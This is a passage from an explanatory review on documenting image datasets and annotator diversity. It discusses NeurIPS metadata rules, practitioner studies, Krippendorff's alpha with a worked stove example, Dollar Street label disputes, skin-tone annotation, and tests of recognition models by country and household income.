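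These percentages leave out captions that name no place. In Re-LAION, those made up 55.1% of captions overall, but 83.0% for kitchens and 84.8% for living rooms, against 19.8% for flags. The method is therefore least informative about the inside of people's homes, including objects such as stoves and beds. The captions that do name a place may not be typical. An American who posts pictures of a new kitchen has little reason to mention the country, while a travel writer in Kenya does, so the real American share could be higher than the count.

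A caption may also name a place where the picture wasn't taken, since a "Moroccan kitchen" could be in London. Nayeem and Rafiei stress this about their own count, which matched captions against lists of countries, nationalities, capitals and some cities. In CC12M they found Iceland first, with 10.24% of the captions they could assign, and the United States second, with 9.99%, whereas Basu and colleagues found the United States and Britain at the top. Nayeem and Rafiei do not treat the Icelandic result as an error, and they did not limit their count to the 20 subjects. But the two studies could lead to quite different conclusions about how well CC12M covers a particular country.

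Even a perfect count of images by country would not show how they are split between rich and poor households, or how varied they are. Basu and colleagues estimated variety from how much CLIP's vectors for the images differed. In Re-LAION, this estimate correlated only moderately (0.54) with the number of images from a country. Norway had more images than Mexico but less variety, as its captions were mostly about mountains, views and bridges. The estimate could understate the variety of images from poorer places, which CLIP may represent badly. Basu and colleagues ask future dataset builders to record where images come from themselves.

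### What NeurIPS and the EU now require

Some dataset makers must now document their data. In May 2026, the chairs of the NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets Track announced that all dataset submissions must include Croissant-RAI fields as well as the core Croissant file (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*). The rule applies only to submissions that introduce new datasets (NeurIPS, 2026). Authors who leave the fields out risk rejection. Arda and colleagues extracted their data in January 2026, before the announcement, so their figures do not show whether the rule has had any effect.

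NeurIPS shortened its list of required fields during the year. An early version of its guidelines told authors to fill in all 20 Croissant-RAI fields where relevant, including annotator demographics and annotations per item. The later version has a minimal set of eight entries, which leaves out both of those. Authors describe annotation in a general entry on how they produced the data, which covers the labelling scheme, instructions, quality control and teams involved, with agreement scores "where available". The limitations entry does cover underrepresented populations, and the sensitive information entry lists geography and socioeconomic status.

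Reviewers check that this information is present. The builder of the thousand stove photographs could satisfy them without mentioning the dispute over charcoal burners. Authors can also have a language model do the writing. Arda and colleagues tested 24 extraction systems and found that they tended to fill in fields that a paper's authors had left undocumented. The best system scored 0.709 out of 1. If authors submit such drafts without checking them, the next audit will find more filled fields but no more information about annotators.

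Arda and colleagues also point to the European Union's AI Act, which they say mandates "structured data governance and training data disclosure". They cite Article 11, on technical documentation, which applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It would not require anything of a research group that only publishes photographs of stoves. A company that trained a high-risk system on those photographs would need to document its data, and would depend on what the group had written down.

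## Whether documentation changes what practitioners do

Even if the builder of the thousand stove photographs described the dispute over charcoal burners in full, the labels would stay the same until somebody read the description and acted on it. To find out whether people do this, researchers have interviewed and observed those who make and use datasets, and have run small experiments.

### How practitioners think about annotators

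In *A hunt for the Snark*, Kapania, Taylor and Wang surveyed 44 machine-learning practitioners and interviewed 16. Most survey respondents agreed that annotator diversity affects dataset quality, but few took it into account when recruiting. In a summary of the study, Wang (2023) reports that teams often chose annotators by language or location and rarely considered their experience or expertise. Many participants worked on language tasks such as translation, so the findings may apply less well to image datasets.

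The practitioners gave several reasons. Many hired through outside platforms and did not know who their annotators were, and the law, privacy concerns and deadlines limited what they could find out. Because they had little contact with annotators, they often resolved inconsistent labels themselves. They also had to keep costs down, and some wanted a working product before they thought about who had labelled the data. The few who did recruit for diversity found it hard to decide which social categories mattered. The standard forms do not solve this problem. For stove photographs, what annotators cook with at home probably matters more than their age or gender, but no form has a field for it.

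Many participants also thought that their tasks had definite answers, which made diversity seem unnecessary. They blamed disagreement on unclear guidelines or on annotators' lack of knowledge or motivation, and used training and quality checks to reduce it. A practitioner with this outlook would treat the three "no" votes on charcoal burners as a sign of faulty instructions and rewrite the instructions, so the next round of labels would contain no disagreement to document. *Dissecting Subjectivity and the "Ground Truth" Illusion in Data Annotation* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews research from 2020 to 2025 at seven leading conferences and criticises the same habit of treating disagreement as technical noise.

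Some dataset makers want diverse annotators and can't get them. In interviews for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), one curator described looking for local experts to label building styles in different parts of the world. Another said it might be illegal in some countries to ask annotators about parts of their personal lives. A blank field for annotators' ethnicity could therefore mean that the makers followed the law.

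*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on companies, is more hopeful. It cites a survey and interview study by Kapania and colleagues as part of its evidence that practitioners increasingly see the importance of diverse annotators. That study appears to be *A hunt for the Snark*. If so, it is weak evidence of a trend, because the researchers surveyed practitioners only once. They also found that awareness seldom changed how practitioners worked.

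### Who decides the categories in labelling firms

Even a diverse group of annotators may have little influence over the labels. The sociologist Milagros Miceli and several colleagues spent some weeks observing and interviewing staff at two image-labelling companies, one in Argentina and one in Bulgaria. Miceli and Schuessler (2021) explain in the Lamarr Institute's *Data Annotation for Computer Vision* that clients set the labels in advance and sent exact instructions. When a picture was ambiguous, annotators relied on the judgement of their managers, who aimed to deliver what the client wanted. Annotators who ignored the instructions could lose their jobs.

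Miceli and Schuessler conclude that differences in power shape datasets far more than annotators' personal views do. Their fieldwork at two firms cannot measure how much more, and unpaid contributors to an academic dataset may be freer to object to instructions. But the finding weakens the case for hiring annotators from more places, because Canadian and Kenyan annotators will all reject charcoal burners if the client's instructions exclude them.

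### Engineers with and without a datasheet

In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested whether a datasheet helps engineers notice ethical problems in unfamiliar data. Boyd recruited 23 people who worked with or studied machine learning, through a meetup group, online forums and referrals, and paid each a $40 gift card. Each participant received a request from a fictional chain of jewellery shops, which wanted software to detect faces in its stores and later to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. They also received 171 photographs of faces, which Boyd had deliberately chosen to be unbalanced, with about 71% appearing to show men and 89% white people. Boyd randomly assigned 11 participants to receive a datasheet as well.

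The participants had about 25 minutes to explore the material and form a plan while thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with neutral questions about the plan and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues.

| When the engineer first mentioned an ethical problem | With a datasheet (11 people) | Without one (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
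| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The one person who never mentioned a problem was given the datasheet but did not read it. Four of the seven people who raised a problem unprompted were reading the datasheet at the time. Two of those four had reached a passage acknowledging that the people in the photographs might not have agreed to their publication, which the photographs could not show. The dispute over charcoal burners is similar, since a photograph of a burner cannot show that three annotators rejected it.

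Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet spoke up, compared with four of the 12 without one. The difference is in the expected direction, but it could easily be chance. If the datasheet had no effect and the same 11 engineers would have spoken up anyway, randomly dividing all 23 into groups of 11 and 12 would still put seven or more of those 11 in the datasheet group about 15% of the time. Boyd also labelled the transcripts while watching recordings of the participants' screens, and so could see who had a datasheet.

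The setting probably made the datasheet more effective than it would be at work. Ten of the 11 people opened it, but they had only a few documents to look at and a researcher listening. Bias in face recognition was also well known, and the sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. Almost everyone raised some ethical problem by the end, with or without a datasheet. Engineers know much less about how stoves vary, so a written record might tell them more. But they might also read that three annotators rejected charcoal burners and not see a problem.

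Readers also differed in how seriously they took the datasheet. One engineer spent over nine minutes thinking through the ethical issues and wanted to know why the makers had deleted some photographs. Another read every section but jokingly dismissed much of it as irrelevant to the task.

Boyd's experiment ended with participants making a plan, and no one trained a model. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 documentation formats and 22 studies of how people use them. They note that Boyd's participants struggled to work out concrete steps whether or not they had a datasheet. One engineer who had a datasheet did want to replace the supplied photographs with images from the shops. Documentation is supposed to encourage such decisions, but the engineer's reason seems to have been technical, since participants widely expected problems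 because the photographs differed from what the shops' cameras would record.

### Adding cards to 42 models

Download counts are one way to observe practitioners' behaviour outside a laboratory. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. A model card describes a trained model, much as a dataset card describes a dataset. They also ran an experiment on popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote cards averaging just under 600 words for 42 of these models, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next, then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. They also tracked 92 similar models, whose documentation they left unchanged, as a comparison group.

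In the second batch, downloads of the models with new cards rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and 2.4% for the comparison models. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but the holiday fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and would have affected the comparison models too. The second batch had only 16 models, so a few that happened to be gaining users could have produced much of its rise.

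Even a reliable increase would be weak evidence that people choose more carefully, since a card that persuaded people not to use an unsuitable model would lower the count. An equivalent experiment on datasets would have to record which dataset people chose after reading that one contained few photographs from poor homes.

### World Wide Dishes

World Wide Dishes is a food dataset whose organisers let contributors influence what it recorded. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers collected 765 dishes associated with 106 countries, with names in 131 languages. Only 372 images accompany the dishes. Contributors filled in an online form, mostly on phones, and "community ambassadors" with ties to each region recruited and helped them.

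The organisers decided not to define a correct or authentic version of any dish, or to say which country it came from. A dish can belong to several places, and 101 dishes do. Hall and colleagues contrast this with a large existing dataset that has a single dish called "pottage" for eight African countries, although each country has its own version with its own ingredients. The form captures this diversity within a label by recording ingredients, region and local name alongside the dish. People in the early discussion groups also suggested questions the organisers would not have thought of, such as which utensils people use and when they eat the dish. Annotators at the two labelling firms had no comparable say over their clients' categories.

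The organisers still cleaned the data, removed duplicates within each country, made the wording uniform and consulted ambassadors about inconsistencies. For privacy, they stored contributors' ages and nationalities separately and published the dishes anonymously. Users can learn a great deal about the food, but they cannot check whether, for example, older and younger contributors described it differently.

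The project required a lot of unpaid work. Twelve organisers and more than 170 ambassadors and contributors took part, and planning, building and running it took about a year. The organisers rewrote the consent form because contributors could not understand the university-approved version. They also held regular sessions to explain image licences after people uploaded pictures they had no right to share. Some ambassadors hesitated to ask friends and family to work for nothing. In comparison, the researchers who repeated ImageNet's annotation on a budget paid about two cents an answer.

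Even so, coverage depended heavily on who took part. Nigeria's 103 dishes came from 22 people, but all 33 from the Philippines came from one person, whose idea of Filipino food is the only one in the dataset. Apart from one author who joined later, Hall and colleagues ran the project, so their description of its successes is not an outside assessment. They describe using the database to look for bias in the text and images that existing models generate. This can reveal what a model gets wrong about a dish but does not change the model, and 372 images would be very few to train one on.

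### Box-ticking, responsibility and the power to act

The most common complaint about documentation is that people treat it as a chore. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger and colleagues (2022) asked 14 practitioners at one large technology company to answer questions from the datasheet format, and found existing documentation "largely ad hoc and myopic". Winecoff and Bogen collect similar findings that practitioners in a hurry copy text from other systems' documentation or leave questions unanswered, and that employers rarely reward them for doing better. Organisations tend to make documentation a priority only when regulations or clients require it.

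Miceli and Schuessler make a second complaint, that researchers blame annotators for biased data when clients impose the categories. A form that asks for annotators' ages and ethnicities but nothing about the client would encourage the same mistake. Someone who found that a dataset had no charcoal burners labelled "stove" would look for an explanation in the list of annotators, and might never learn about the instructions they were given. Miceli and Schuessler still favour documentation, but they want it to identify the people involved in labelling, who had authority over whom, and the reasons for the labels. Their objection is a better argument for adding questions to the forms than for abandoning them.

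Supporters reply that documentation makes problems visible to people who can do something about them. Winecoff and Bogen add that nobody can tell how annotation was done by examining a finished system, and that it may be very hard to reconstruct later. This is a strong argument for documenting early, but a less convincing one that documentation leads people to change the data, because its readers often have little power to do so. A client who excluded charcoal burners already knows what the instructions were. An engineer who downloads the photographs a year later may learn about the exclusion from the form, but usually has no budget to collect and label more pictures.

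Reid and Williams (2023) argue in *Right the Docs* that documentation can address bias only if it prompts a practitioner to act, for example by rebalancing a training set, collecting more varied data or adjusting a model. They interviewed 13 people who work with voice recordings or similar data. One interviewee needed to know speakers' gender to balance a training set and to check how well the system worked for men and women. Sometimes the documentation contained that information, but otherwise the interviewee had to search the recordings for it or could not find it. This example clearly links a record to a decision about training data, but it is one person's account, and Reid and Williams did not measure the effect on a system.

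To balance a set of stove photographs in the same way, an engineer would need to know the fuel shown in each one.

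## Experiments that show the same picture to different people

Recording where annotators live is useful only if people in different places answer differently. To test this, researchers have shown the same pictures to people from several countries, or to several people from one country, and compared their answers. The results depend on the question. Annotators in different places rejected the names of household objects at similar rates, but annotators' judgements of skin tone varied by region. People judging AI-generated pictures of life in their own country often disagreed with their compatriots.

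### Krippendorff's alpha

In the invented set of a thousand stove photographs, pairs of annotators gave the same answer 94.4% of the time, although three of the ten annotators rejected every charcoal burner. The percentage is high partly because nearly every answer was "yes", so two people who answered without looking would usually have matched. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Its general form, as Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives it, is

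alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement, which for yes-or-no answers is the share of pairs of answers to the same picture that differ. De is the expected disagreement, the share that would differ if the pairs were drawn at random from the answers to all the pictures. Alpha is 1 when annotators always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less often. For answers on a numerical scale, the formula in *krippendorffsalpha*, an article about a software package of that name, squares the distance between two answers, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

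Suppose two Canadians and two Kenyans look at six photographs and say whether each one shows a stove.

| Photograph | Canadian A | Canadian B | Kenyan C | Kenyan D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas hob | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Electric cooker | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Charcoal burner, lit | no | no | yes | yes |
| Charcoal burner, unlit | no | no | yes | yes |
| Refrigerator | no | no | no | no |
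| Washing machine | no | no | no | no |

Four annotators form six pairs per photograph, or 36 pairs across the six photographs. On each of the two charcoal burner photographs, four of the six pairs disagree, so the observed disagreement, Do, is 8/36, or 0.222. The 24 answers consist of 12 "yes" and 12 "no". Whichever answer one picks first, 12 of the remaining 23 are the opposite, so the disagreement expected by chance, De, is 12/23, or 0.522. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.222/0.522 = 0.57.

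The two annotators within each country agree on everything, so alpha is 1 for the Canadians and 1 for the Kenyans, and all the disagreement is between the countries. Suppose instead that Canadian A and Kenyan C accept the charcoal burners while Canadian B and Kenyan D reject them. Eight of the 36 pairs still differ, half the answers are still "yes", and alpha for all four people is still 0.57, but alpha within each country drops to 0.39. Researchers therefore can't tell from a single alpha for the whole dataset whether people disagree mainly between countries or within them. They have to calculate it for each group separately, which requires annotator-level labels and a record of each annotator's country.

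Alpha also depends on what else is in the dataset. For the thousand stove photographs it is 0.19, because the answers varied so little that chance alone would have produced high agreement. If the builder added 1,000 photographs of refrigerators and all ten annotators rejected every one, alpha would rise to 0.94, even though the answers about the stoves stayed the same. This makes it risky to compare alphas from different datasets, or to call annotators careless because their alpha is low.

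### Dollar Street labels checked in five countries

Gustafson, Richards and colleagues at Meta (2023), in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, checked whether other people agree with the Dollar Street families about which belongings fit each label. They hired ten annotators in South East Asia to look at about 14,000 of the photographs, mainly to describe features such as texture and lighting that might explain models' errors. The annotators also said whether they agreed with each photograph's label, and they disagreed for 2,476 photographs (18.1%).

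The researchers then asked annotators in other countries to judge these disputed photographs, but their two accounts of this second round differ. According to the main text, 79 annotators in six countries gave 12,507 answers. According to the appendix, there were 44 annotators in five countries (13 in Brazil, nine in Nigeria, eight each in India and the United States, and six in the United Arab Emirates), and one person from each country judged each photograph. Five answers for each of 2,476 photographs would make 12,380, close to the reported total, so five countries seems the better description of most of the work.

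Annotators from the region where a photograph was taken rejected its label 49.1% of the time, compared with 46.8% for annotators from elsewhere. Gustafson and colleagues conclude that regional differences in how people understand the labels are not a significant source of the variation within them. If people from the family's region had understood its choice better, they should have rejected it less often than outsiders did, but they rejected it slightly more often.

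Rejection varied far more by object than by region. The table lists the five labels that annotators rejected most often, then the five they rejected least often.

| Label | Share of answers that rejected it |
|---|---|
| Toilet paper | 88.4% |
| Refrigerators | 83.5% |
| Toothbrushes | 79.3% |
| Sofas | 77.8% |
| Diapers | 72.0% |
| Cleaning floors | 14.5% |
| Trash | 14.3% |
| Plates of food | 12.3% |
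| Fruit trees | 11.8% |
| Medication | 10.0% |

Armchairs, showers, kitchen sinks, wall clocks and radios are the rest of the ten most rejected labels. Most of these are manufactured goods that a poor household may replace with something else. The least rejected labels include broad words such as "homes" and "trash", which fit the versions found in rich and poor households equally well.

Gustafson and colleagues call the labels at the top of the list the most disputed, but for "toilet paper" the annotators mostly agreed with each other and disagreed with the families. If each annotator had an 88.4% chance of rejecting each picture, any two would give the same answer about 79% of the time. This is diversity within a label, and annotators from five countries rejected the household's answer almost as consistently as a single annotator would. Hiring annotators from the same part of the world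 as the family would not have preserved the family's answer.

Annotators could also suggest a different name for what they saw, and Gustafson and colleagues print some of these suggestions under photographs from the three most rejected labels. The suggested names are probably more useful to a dataset builder than the votes, which show only that a label describes a picture badly.

The similar regional rates are limited evidence for several reasons. The second round covered only photographs that somebody in South East Asia had already questioned, so it missed objects that were accepted there but would have seemed odd to a Brazilian. The regions were as large as Africa or Asia, so a Nigerian counted as local to a photograph from Malawi, and the appendix lists no annotators in Europe. Equal averages could also hide opposite opinions, if Indians rejected one set of pictures and Americans another.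 Most importantly, paid annotators in Lagos or São Paulo may well own refrigerators and buy toilet paper in rolls. Comparing annotators by household income might have given a different result, but the researchers did not report their incomes.

### Skin tone

Annotators can usually check an object label against something, such as whether food goes in the clay pot. Skin tone is harder to label because lighting and people's own ideas about race affect how they see it. These labels matter because researchers use them to test whether face recognition and similar systems work equally well for everyone.

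*Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) studied labels on the ten-shade Monk Skin Tone scale. The sociologist Ellis Monk, a co-author, created the scale. The researchers released the Monk Skin Tone Examples dataset, with 1,515 images and 31 videos of 19 people who together span the scale. A photographer took all the pictures of each person within four hours, so that tanning could not change the correct label, but varied the pose and lighting. Monk picked the picture that best represented each person's skin and approved its label. For each person, the researchers also chose a matching picture with difficult lighting.

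The researchers first asked ten professional photographers, five in India and five in the United States, to label both sets, about a week apart. They had considered dermatologists, but in a pilot the dermatologists tended to judge the skin under people's clothes, as they would for a patient. The photographers' labels were fairly consistent within each country. They differed significantly between the countries on three pictures, two of them of the same person, whom the Indian photographers placed mostly between shades 3 and 5 and the Americans between 5 and 7. The researchers dropped one person because of a programming error, which left 36 pictures. The evidence for a difference between the countries is weak, because about two significant differences in 36 tests could arise by chance.

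A larger experiment by Schumann and colleagues is more convincing. Five trained annotators in each of five countries (India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana) chose a shade for each image, which gave 25 answers per image. Consistency was measured with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between the people pictured rather than between the annotators. It ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 within the countries, so annotators agreed closely with others in their own country. But the answers differed significantly between countries, with each country using the scale a little differently, as the Canadians and Kenyans did in the invented table.

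The pattern held on Open Images, a large public collection of ordinary photographs, where annotators labelled 86,809 faces. With so many faces, however, even a slight difference between regions would be statistically significant, so the test shows that the regions differ but not whether the difference would matter to someone using the labels.

The median of all 25 answers was within one shade of Monk's label for 18 of the 19 people. Schumann and colleagues treat one shade as an acceptable error, following earlier research. This is generous on a ten-point scale, since two regions could give answers two shades apart and both be acceptable. Comparing the answers with Monk's also makes one scholar's judgement the standard for a label that the researchers describe as subjective. That is reasonable for using Monk's scale as he intended, but less so for learning how people in Ghana or Hungary see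 skin tone.

The researchers advise having at least two annotators in each of at least five regions, or ten answers per image, where three is usual. For well-lit pictures, one per region is probably enough. They estimated this with the Spearman–Brown formula. If r is the reliability of one annotator's answers, the reliability of the average of k annotators is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With an r of 0.8, for example, five annotators would reach 0.95 and ten would reach 0.98, so most of the gain comes early. The formula assumes that annotators are interchangeable. Ten annotators from one country would give a stable average, but only for that country, so covering the five regions is a more important part of the advice than having ten annotators. Schumann and colleagues also suggest hiring annotators from the region where people will use a system, though they say this needs more study.

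### How the task itself changes the answers

In *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) reviewed 50 papers from 2017 to 2022 to see how computer-vision researchers usually obtain skin tone labels. Only nine papers described their labelling procedure in detail, analysed uncertainty or disagreement, and reported how many of their pictures showed each skin tone. Of the other 41, at least 34 did not analyse uncertainty, ten did not describe the procedure, and seven did not make clear who the annotators were. Four of the 50 used racial terms as skin tones, including one with a category called "Asian-skin".

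Barrett and colleagues then ran an experiment with 165 people in the United States. For each of six pictures, participants marked on a continuous line the lightest and darkest skin tones that might fit, with colour swatches underneath. The researchers used the width of each range to measure a person's uncertainty and the spread between people to measure disagreement. They randomly varied whether the swatches came from the Monk scale or dermatologists' six-point Fitzpatrick scale, whether the swatches ran from light to dark or dark to light, and whether the pictures were portraits or close-ups of skin conditions with little or no face showing.

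People agreed more about the portraits (p = 0.0015 for one end of the range and 0.0029 for the other). Barrett and colleagues suggest that a face might give annotators useful context, or that annotators might guess the person's race and choose a shade to match. In the second case, the extra agreement would come from a shared assumption and make the labels look better than they are. Without a reference answer like Monk's, they could not tell which group of labels was more accurate.

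Annotators who saw the scale ordered from dark to light marked narrower ranges, indicating less uncertainty (p = 0.029). The researchers suggest that the less familiar order made people think harder, but they did not test this. The finding needs repeating, because they examined six effects on uncertainty, and six independent tests would produce at least one result this strong by chance about 16% of the time. The choice of scale made no significant difference by itself, nor did the annotators' own skin tone. The skin tone result is weak, because 78.2% of the annotators were White and few had dark skin.

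A dataset builder who recorded annotators' countries but not the order of the swatches might therefore mistake an effect of the form for an effect of nationality. CrowdWorkSheets recommends recording the exact instructions, which would help, but the screen layout and the other pictures shown also affect annotators' answers.

### Judging generated pictures of one's own country

Text-to-image models, which make a picture from a written prompt, raise a more obviously subjective question, namely whether a picture of a Hindu wedding or a Polish family meal looks right to people who know such occasions. In *CULTURALFRAMES*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) asked people from ten countries. They wrote 983 prompts about subjects such as greetings, religion and festivals, used four models to generate 3,637 images, and showed each image to three annotators from the country it was meant to depict.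 Annotators had to have been born in that country, have its nationality and have spent most of their childhood there. They also had to live there, except for China, where the researchers could not otherwise find enough people.

Despite these strict conditions, agreement was low. Alpha was 0.32 for how well the image matched the prompt, 0.28 for its visual quality and 0.36 for the overall score. Nayak and colleagues note that similar studies report comparable figures. They attribute the disagreement partly to the subjectivity of cultural judgement, but agreement was lowest on visual quality, which depends less on culture. Much of the disagreement may come from asking people to give marks out of one or five.

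The annotators' comments support this. Two Polish annotators saw a picture meant to show a family passing round a platter of pierogi, and both objected that the food was not pierogi. One scored the picture 0 for matching the prompt and the other scored it 0.5. Alpha counts this as a disagreement, though both saw the same fault and differed only over how much to take off for it. In other cases, annotators noticed different things. One wrote that the fish looked raw in a picture meant to show Brazilian families sharing fish on Good Friday, and another wrote that the people did not look Brazilian. Here the separate answers contain more information than any combined score, but only because the researchers also asked for reasons.

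Nayak and colleagues also compared people within a country by age and gender. Across all ten countries, men gave an average score of 0.74 for matching the prompt and women gave 0.72, a gap only slightly larger than the 0.01 between randomly formed groups. The gap was larger in some countries. In Chile, women averaged 0.80 and men 0.68, while in China men averaged 0.70 and women 0.60. Annotators aged 45 and over averaged 0.68 overall, compared with 0.75 for those under 25. In Chile, the averages for these age groups were 0.45 and 0.77, but this is weak evidence because the country had 35 annotators with an average age of 31, so the older group was probably only a handful of people.

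Annotators in several Asian countries gave lower scores. Annotators in Japan and Iran complained mostly about things the prompt had implied but not mentioned, such as a missing ritual, while those in Canada and Germany complained mostly that the picture did not show what the prompt asked for. The models may draw Japan worse than Canada, or Japanese annotators may be stricter. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because each country's annotators saw only images of their own country. Separating them would require showing the Japanese pictures to Canadians as well, who would be poor judges of them.

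In *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) used much smaller groups. They generated 312 images of eight countries with Google's Gemini, on themes such as breakfast and birthday parties. For each country, a member of the research team and a few outside volunteers from the same culture scored the images and then discussed them. There were 16 volunteers in all. The average alpha across the seven questions was 0.53 for Pakistan, 0.42 for Ireland and 0.36 for Kazakhstan, but 0.01 for South Korea and −0.06 for Nigeria. The Irish and Pakistani groups each consisted of women of about the same age, which Kiden and colleagues think explains their agreement.

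The discussions showed where some of the other disagreements came from. Some of Gemini's pictures showed Swiss people in lederhosen from Bavaria, in southern Germany. The one German-speaking Swiss annotator marked these pictures as incoherent, while the French-speaking members of the group, who knew less about either region's dress, did not notice. Only the youngest member of the South Korean group found several faces demeaning, because she associated their "double eyelids" with pressure to look a certain way. The Swiss said all the pictures of their country were stereotyped but none were demeaning, since Switzerland promotes the same idealised image to tourists. The Ugandans were shown thatched huts even when the prompt named the capital, and they feared such pictures would put tourists off.

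The Swiss answers also show a limit of alpha. On both of those questions, every Swiss annotator gave the same answer for every picture, and the paper reports an alpha of 1.00. But when all answers are identical, observed and expected disagreement are both zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. The 1.00 is therefore a convention and does not show that the Swiss could tell a demeaning picture from a harmless one.

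### Country, group size and wording

The lederhosen example shows why a country is a poor stand-in for a culture. A record that read "three annotators, all Swiss" would have been correct but left out the only fact that explained their answers. Some of the Nigerian volunteers judged the pictures by what is usual among the Igbo, one of Nigeria's many peoples, and Irish people living abroad objected more to the constant pints of Guinness than those in Ireland did. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that equating cultures with countries overlooks minorities and emigrants. Dataset builders still use countries because people know which one they come from and recruitment platforms can filter by it. For photographs of stoves, an urban Kenyan with a gas hob may have more in common with a Canadian than with a Kenyan who cooks on charcoal, and recording only nationality would group the two Kenyans together.

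Small groups make it hard to tell which of a person's characteristics explains their answer. In the Nigerian group, two men saw nothing demeaning in a picture but a woman did. She was also the only one of the three who still lived in Nigeria, so her answer could reflect her sex, where she lives or her own taste. Gustafson and colleagues had one annotator per country for each photograph, so for any single picture they could not tell whether an answer reflected the annotator's country or only the annotator. They could separate the two only by averaging over many pictures, and an average is little help in identifying which photographs people in a country would reject. Kiden and colleagues accept that their groups are too small for firm statistics and use the scores mainly to decide what to discuss.

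A badly worded question can also produce what looks like a cultural difference. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a Strange Pic*, collected 5,372 comments from 637 annotators of varied ethnicity, age and gender who were judging whether generated images were harmful. The guidelines influenced which images people flagged and the reasons they gave. Annotators also counted distorted faces and mismatches between picture and prompt as harm, which the categories on the form did not cover. If one group interpreted "harmful" as including "badly drawn" and another did not, their scores would differ, and a researcher who looked only at the scores might conclude that the groups had different moral values.

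Translation adds to the problem, since annotators who read a question in different languages may understand it differently. Similarly, DeVries and colleagues got different photographs for the same noun in English and Hindi. Schumann and colleagues say they did not study the language of the task.

In the stove example, a dataset builder could ask the Canadians and Kenyans both "Does this picture show a stove?" and "Do people cook on this?" If they differ on the first question but agree on the second, they see the same object and disagree about the English word "stove".

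## Tests of trained models by country and household income

Dollar Street lists each home's country and monthly income, so a researcher can run a trained model on the photographs and sort its mistakes by country and income. This shows which households' stoves and other objects the model fails to recognise, but it doesn't change the model.

### Six recognition systems in 2019

DeVries and colleagues were among the first to test trained models by country and household income. They used 20,455 Dollar Street photographs to test five commercial services (from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai) and a research model trained on public images. Each system returned a ranked list of guesses, and annotators counted a photograph as recognised if any of the first five matched its label. All six systems ranked "food" first for a photograph of soap from a Nepali family living on $288 a month. Microsoft's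 next guesses were cheese, bread, cake and sandwich.

The six systems' average accuracy was about 10% lower on images from homes with incomes below $50 a month than on images from homes with incomes above $3,500 a month. It was about 15 percentage points lower for Somalia and Burkina Faso than for the United States. All six systems did better on images from richer homes, so the problem was not limited to one company's product.

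Poor homes are mostly in poor countries, so a low score for Somalia could come from Somali objects or from Somali incomes. To separate the two, DeVries and colleagues repeated the analysis using only photographs from India, the country with the most. Accuracy on these 2,221 photographs still rose with household income, so country cannot be the only reason for the gap. But each income group had only about 200 photographs, so chance could shift one system's accuracy by about three points. Rich and poor homes in India also differ in ways other than income. For instance, poor families are more likely to live in villages, and perhaps in darker houses.

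All the annotators who judged the guesses were in the United States, and they decided, for example, whether "pot" was a fair answer for a family's refrigerator. DeVries and colleagues looked at examples and thought the annotators' location had very little effect, but they did not measure it.

"Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?" suggests that training data caused the gap in accuracy between countries and income levels. Using location data from Flickr, it found that ImageNet and two similar collections had far too few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia for their populations. But it did not test the explanation by training a model on a different mix of pictures.

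### CLIP and the poorest quarter of the photographs

Four years later, Nwatu and colleagues tested CLIP on the full Dollar Street dataset, without the subjective labels. They found a moderate rank correlation of 0.35 between household income and how well CLIP matched a photograph to its label, but many photographs from poor homes scored higher than photographs from rich ones.

They also divided the photographs into four groups of about equal size by income.

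| Quarter of the photographs | Monthly income | Average CLIP score | Recall for "toilet paper" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | $26.90 to $195 | 0.233 | 7.3% |
| Lower middle | $195.40 to $685 | 0.250 | 36.7% |
| Upper middle | $694 to $1,998 | 0.257 | 69.9% |
| Richest | $2,001 to $19,671 | 0.256 | 86.5% |

The average scores are from the smallest of the three CLIP versions tested. They differ by only 0.024, and it is hard to say what that means in practice. Recall, the share of a label's images that the model finds, is easier to interpret. Suppose 100 photographs have the label "stove", 50 from rich homes and 50 from poor ones. CLIP scores every photograph in the dataset against "This is a photo of a stove", and the researcher keeps the 100 with the highest scores, to match the number labelled "stove". If these include 45 stoves from rich homes and 15 from poor ones, recall is 60% overall,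 90% for the rich homes and 30% for the poor ones. The other 40 photographs kept have other labels, such as "oven".

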